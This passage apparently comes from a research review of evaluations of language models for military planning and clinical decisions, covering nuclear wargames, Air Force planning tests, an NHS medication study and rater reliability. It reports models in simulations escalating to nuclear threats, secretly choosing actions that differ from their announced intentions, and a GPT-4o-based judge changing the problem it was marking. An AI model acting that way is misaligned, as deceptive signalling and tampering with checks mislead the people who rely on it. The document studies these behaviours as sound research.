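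The score seems to distinguish a paraphrase from a change of content, at least on average and for general-knowledge answers. It is much less clear whether the score measures how far a decision has changed. The researchers print a pair of GPT-4 plans with a score of 0.73, as high as the average for the most inconsistent set of answers. One plan calls for talks through the United Nations, stronger defences and the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer. The other calls for a closed meeting of the UN Security Council, a hotline, money for automated defences and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means. The differences in detail matter to a ship's captain, but both plans combine diplomacy with stronger defences, and neither recommends an attack.

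"Fire if the ships approach" and "do not fire if the ships approach" share nearly all their words and might get a low inconsistency score. A better test would have officers list the decisions in each plan, such as whether to fire or withdraw, and count how many differ between plans.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Lowering it made the plans more consistent, but even at 0.2 they differed more than paraphrases of the same plan would. For most models, rewording the prompt at temperature zero without changing its meaning caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. Setting the temperature to zero therefore wouldn't be enough to give a military consistent plans, since two officers would rarely word a question identically.

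### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

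| Model | Games reaching the level of tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450 points on Payne's scale) in 95% of games. That figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because the scale puts a threat of strategic attack (850) above an actual tactical strike. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use", but it would still count as passing 450.

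Some of the 2024 results persist in the newer models, which also tended to escalate and differed from one another. None of them chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Payne's tournament can't show whether newer models are more consistent, because it spread only 21 games over seven scenarios and six pairings.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four matches against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change. Still, a safety test without time pressure could have made GPT-5.2 look much more peaceful than it was.

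Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that the threat of certain defeat could override. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. GPT-4's lower rate of violence than GPT-4-Base is consistent with this explanation, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

### Escalation and the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games show how language models behave, not how human leaders would. They suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models learn from those texts, but not from the private discussions in which officials express doubts. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without access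 to the data.

The rules and prompts give more direct reasons for doubt. Payne's game includes random accidents that replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, never a milder one. Accidents happened in 86% of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model had chosen a large but limited nuclear campaign in one case and a final warning in the other. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. Claude justified pressing its advantage by quoting an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Since every game ended with a winner, a model that made concessions was likely to lose.

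The rules alone can't explain how far the models escalated. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models on the same game, changing only the language. Two fictional nations compete for a resource, only one of them has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models that had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use took part once the researchers presented the decision as an academic game.

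The rates of nuclear use in these games shouldn't be taken as predictions about a real crisis. The models' sensitivity to deadlines and wording matters more for real use, because a commander's staff would also give a model goals and time limits, and might not notice how their wording affects its advice. Researchers could measure the effect of the rules by rerunning the same games with rewards for compromise and with accidents that go in both directions.

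None of these studies compared the decisions of commanders advised by a model with those of unaided commanders. Rivera and colleagues worry that overreliance could leave a model effectively in charge even when a person formally decides. The results from doctors and caseworkers make that a reasonable concern, but officers may behave differently.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested software on narrower planning problems in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in August 2025. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. According to the US Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than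 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

That is about 300 options per problem, far more than a commander could read. The department also mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid, and one correction to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 options would be invalid, and a person or another system would have to find them.

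In DASH-3, the tools drafted courses of action that took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

The case for such tools is strong if these figures are accurate. Officers could consider several workable plans in the time it now takes to write one, and they could replan quickly when something changed. Ordinary software can also easily check many of the requirements, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, though it cannot calculate whether a threat will make an enemy back down.

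The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool's 97% against the 48% for typical human performance. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. To interpret the ratings, an outsider would need to know who the judges were, how many plans they rated and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. A viable plan could work, but it would not necessarily succeed or be the best choice.

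It is also unclear how much these results reveal about LLMs, because the Air Force refers to "AI systems" and algorithms, which could mean language models, conventional planning software or both. The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that at least one tool in DASH-2 used generative AI. For DASH-3, Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that his team observed no hallucinations. How reassuring that is depends on how many plans the team checked. Breaking Defense contrasts his statement with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors that an officer with a minute to decide could easily miss.

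The DASH figures come from exercises, so they don't establish how reliable the tools would be in real operations. Shrivastava and colleagues cite reports that the US Army and Marine Corps have adopted language models to help with battle planning, but adoption isn't evidence of reliability. Records of how often officers used, corrected or rejected the models' plans, and of what happened when they carried out the plans, would be better evidence. Armed forces may keep such records, but they have obvious reasons not to publish them.

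## How the literature tests more than accuracy

The best-known review of what health researchers measure when they evaluate language models is by Bedi and colleagues, who covered 519 studies in JAMA in 2025. The shares below come from a summary of that review in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, and the last column converts them to numbers of studies.

| What the studies did | Share | Number of studies |
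|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 95.4% | About 495 |
| Measured fairness | 15.8% | About 82 |
| Used real patient data | 5% | About 26 |
| Considered deployment | 4.6% | About 24 |
| Measured calibration | 1.2% | About 6 |

Some studies must have measured both accuracy and fairness, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. The review stops in early 2024, so practice may have improved since. Newer reviews cover narrower groups of studies. For instance, *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* covers 81 studies, most of them about mental health. Half of the 81 concentrated on accuracy.

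*Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what accuracy scores can miss. A statistical model (not a language model) ranked patients with bladder cancer well by their risk of dying, but its predicted survival times were so far off that its developers called it unsuitable for counselling individual patients.

Many studies also leave out details needed to repeat them. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology studies in which 43.0% gave their full prompts, 21.5% gave the model's version and the date of use, and 17.2% gave the settings that control randomness.

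### One system, several scores

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could check that patients' medicines were safe and appropriate. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded records of patients in north-west England. It had no free-text notes or reference works to consult. For each patient, it had to decide whether anything needed attention, list the problems and propose what to do. An experienced clinician marked its answers for 277 patients, a sample chosen to include many complex cases.

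| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did it flag the patients who had a problem? (sensitivity) | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| Did it leave the other patients alone? (specificity) | 59 of 71 (83.1%) |
| Did it identify all the problems correctly? | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| Did it also propose the right action? | 71 of 206 (34.5%) |
| Was everything right, across all patients? | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The 46.9% includes 59 patients for whom the right answer was to do nothing. When there was a problem, the system got everything right only about a third of the time. For another 46 patients, it identified the problems and proposed an action that was partly right, so a pharmacist might still have found the answer useful.

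The system's flags would also be less dependable in an ordinary practice. Three-quarters of the sample had a problem, so 94.5% of the flags were correct. If a practice ran the system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a problem, and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag all 100 and about 152 of the others. About 60% of its flags would then be false alarms.

### Why the answers were wrong

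Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them into five types:

- Overconfidence (51). The system usually acted before gathering enough information. It recommended withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, when it should have suggested asking the specialist, since stopping could bring back a serious disease.
- Following a guideline that didn't suit the patient (49). A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped several heart drugs nine months earlier, and the system recommended restarting every one.
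- Misunderstanding how British health care works (30). One patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The system treated this as a duplicate, but no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg.
- Factual errors (25). In three separate cases, the system gave three different wrong descriptions of Monomil XL, a heart drug.
- Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal (23). It advised one woman to stop her contraceptive pill first and discuss alternatives afterwards.

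The researchers conclude that failures of context outnumbered factual errors by six to one, and they question the usual focus on giving models more medical knowledge. But the ratio depends on how they classified the failures. They attribute the 30 failures about British practice to missing knowledge, and counting those as factual errors would reduce the ratio to about two to one.

A clinician judged that if someone had followed the advice unchecked, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The researchers warn against reading this as proof of safety, because reviewing long-term medicines presents fewer opportunities for serious harm than emergency care.

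### The answer on the clinician's screen

The clinician could see the system's answer while marking it, which may have biased the verdicts towards that answer, an effect called anchoring. This casts most doubt on the 100% sensitivity, which means the clinician never found a problem in a patient the system had passed.

The researchers ran the system ten times on each patient to estimate how much the answer on screen had anchored the clinician's verdicts. When the original run had raised no flag, about 37% of new runs raised one. If the answer had not influenced the verdicts, new runs should match them about as often as the original run did. Normand and colleagues calculate that new runs would match 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the original. They treat the gap of about eight percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

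The system was also inconsistent across the repeated runs. On an automated score from 0 to 1, the best and worst runs for the same patient differed by 0.55 on average, and scores were nearly the same every time for only 14.2% of patients.

That score put gpt-oss-120b well ahead of three smaller models, one of them tuned for medicine. But the reference answers came from the clinician's marks on gpt-oss-120b's own output, so another model that found a different problem may not have received credit for it.

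To test fairness, the researchers added a line to each record that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, respectively. The similar averages are reassuring, but they don't show that each patient got the same advice whichever ethnicity was listed.

### Who rates the answers

Normand and colleagues relied on a clinician for the right answers because the records couldn't supply them. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of past medication reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so the codes were almost uninformative.

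*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (2024) reviewed 142 studies. Medical professionals judged the models' answers in 56.3% of them, while 37.3% used exam questions.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) looked more closely at 71 studies with human raters. Of these, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, 21 had six or more, and three didn't describe their raters clearly. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Similarly, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that 13 of 24 studies of patient information used small expert panels, typically of two to five people.

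Of the 71 studies, 45 had raters score factual correctness, but only 12 assessed potential harm and eight assessed whether the model gave the same answer twice. "Usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and five studies didn't define their measures.

Yang and colleagues report no agreement statistics, but individual studies do. In the studies above, kappa ranged from 0.22 among doctors looking for errors in Kenyan patient visits to 0.77 among law students checking debt cases.

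Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two doctors each call 90% of answers safe. If they picked those answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 86% of answers, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22.

### Why agreement isn't correctness

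A high kappa shows that raters apply similar standards, but those standards may be wrong. If 20 of 100 answers contain a plausible but incorrect dose and neither of two raters looks doses up, the raters could agree on every answer and still pass all 20.

More raters help only if they make different mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time. Doctors from one specialty, working from the same incomplete record, probably fall between these two cases.

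Disagreement also does not always mean that someone was careless. The physicians in Kano may have disagreed about what patients would do after the visit. A study can rely less on raters by using laboratory results or patient outcomes, but many kinds of advice cannot be checked this way.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model score the answers instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this, up to February 2026. OpenAI models were the judges in 67.2% of them.

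| Comparison with human experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These kappas are higher than many reported between human experts, which is a reasonable argument for using model judges on well-defined tasks. But they come from a small part of the literature, and perhaps from the most carefully designed studies. Agreement was generally higher when the judge had a precise checklist than when it rated something open-ended, such as a counselling reply.

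Measured agreement also depends on which experts a judge is compared with. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Small changes to the material can also lower agreement. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts.

Li and colleagues describe several ways LLM judges fail. They can mistake fluent writing for accuracy, or a confident tone for expertise. A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may have the same gaps in knowledge. Judges can also invent flaws in an answer, and one prototype based on GPT-4o changed the problem it was supposed to mark. In Kenya, an OpenAI judge estimated a larger benefit from an OpenAI-based tool than doctors did. This is a good reason to use a judge from another company, though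 it doesn't prove favouritism.

McKinney and colleagues recommend this, along with keeping the same judge throughout a study and having people check a sample of its verdicts. They suggest using the agreement between human raters as a baseline. That baseline is sensible, but a judge that agrees with the raters will also repeat the mistakes they share.

### Running the system in silence

In silent-mode testing, software produces advice from live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees it. McKinney and colleagues place silent testing between tests on past records and randomized trials. AI Consult ran in much the same way for the Kenyan officers in the comparison group, who couldn't see its alerts.

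A test on old records can accidentally include information from later in the patient's care. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model meant to detect sepsis that has data showing the patient has already had antibiotics. Silent testing largely avoids this because the later information doesn't exist yet. It can also show how many alerts staff would get, how long they would wait for an answer, and how the software handles missing data.

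It can't show what people would do with the advice. Researchers still need a way to decide who was right when the software and the clinician disagree. The results may not last, because companies update commercial models without notice. Yost and colleagues cite a widely used model whose accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. That was an older model, but a hospital would still need to repeat its tests after each update.

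### Predicting which answers clinicians reject

Once staff can see the answers, researchers can also study their reactions. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot inside the patient records system of an American academic medical centre. Staff could give each answer a thumbs up or down, but did so for only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%), and 878 of those were usable.

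The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a person would give a chatbot's answer a thumbs down, before the chatbot had written it. The model's inputs were the question, the person's job and department, and which of two language models would reply. Each week, the researchers tested it on new questions and then added those to its training data. Over 19 weeks, its AUROC was 0.719 (95% interval 0.670 to 0.767), compared with about 0.62 with the question alone.

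That is a moderate ability to rank questions by risk. The next table shows what it would mean in practice for the 427 rated answers in the test, 168 of which staff had rejected.

| Setting | Rejected answers it flagged | Accepted answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 of 168 | 3 of 259 |
| Middle | 138 of 168 | 125 of 259 |
| Lenient | 167 of 168 | 248 of 259 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to withhold answers and the lenient one to trigger warnings or extra checks. The strict setting raises few false alarms but misses 87% of rejections. The lenient setting flags 97% of all answers, so it is hardly better than putting a warning on every answer.

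Users may give a correct answer a thumbs down for its style or for leaving out a detail. The researchers call a rejection a noisy sign that the user found the answer unhelpful. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Unell and colleagues think that physicians expected more detail. But one physician complained of false information, so physicians may also have noticed mistakes that other staff accepted. Nobody checked the answers, so the ratings can't show why physicians rejected more of them.

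This matters for safety because the predictions depend heavily on who is asking. If nurse practitioners accept more wrong answers, the system will learn to treat their questions as low-risk and give them fewer warnings, even though they need warnings most.

The answers that staff reject can differ widely from the answers that are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. Staff notice and reject 30 of those, and also reject 70 correct answers that they find unhelpful. A system that predicted every rejection would flag 100 answers but catch only 30 of the 100 errors. A hospital could measure the actual difference between rejections and errors by having experts check a random sample of accepted, rejected and unrated answers without knowing which were which.

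### Teams compared with the better partner

Ratings of answers, whoever gives them, don't measure whether a person decides better with the system. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person and an AI working together scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team falls at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

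Teaming people with AI lowered performance on average when the task was to make a decision. Teams did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text. Teaming also tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lower it when the AI was better.

The formula in the opening example suggests one reason. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone and has an adviser who is right 60% of the time can reach 84%, but only by telling good advice from bad. For example, they could follow 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. People who are good at a task are probably better at spotting bad advice about it. When the adviser is much stronger than the person, people mostly lose accuracy by overruling good advice, as in the opening example.

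The same researchers' 2026 synthesis on generative AI found a similar pattern with a larger shortfall. The two analyses used different methods and studies, so the larger shortfall doesn't show that teams have become worse.

Comparing a person who uses software with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test, and not always the relevant one. A hospital that must keep a doctor responsible for each decision can't use the software alone, so it mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it. Doing worse than the better of the two matters more where an organisation could reasonably automate part of the work, such as finding a date in a court file, because adding a person to that step may make it both slower and less accurate.
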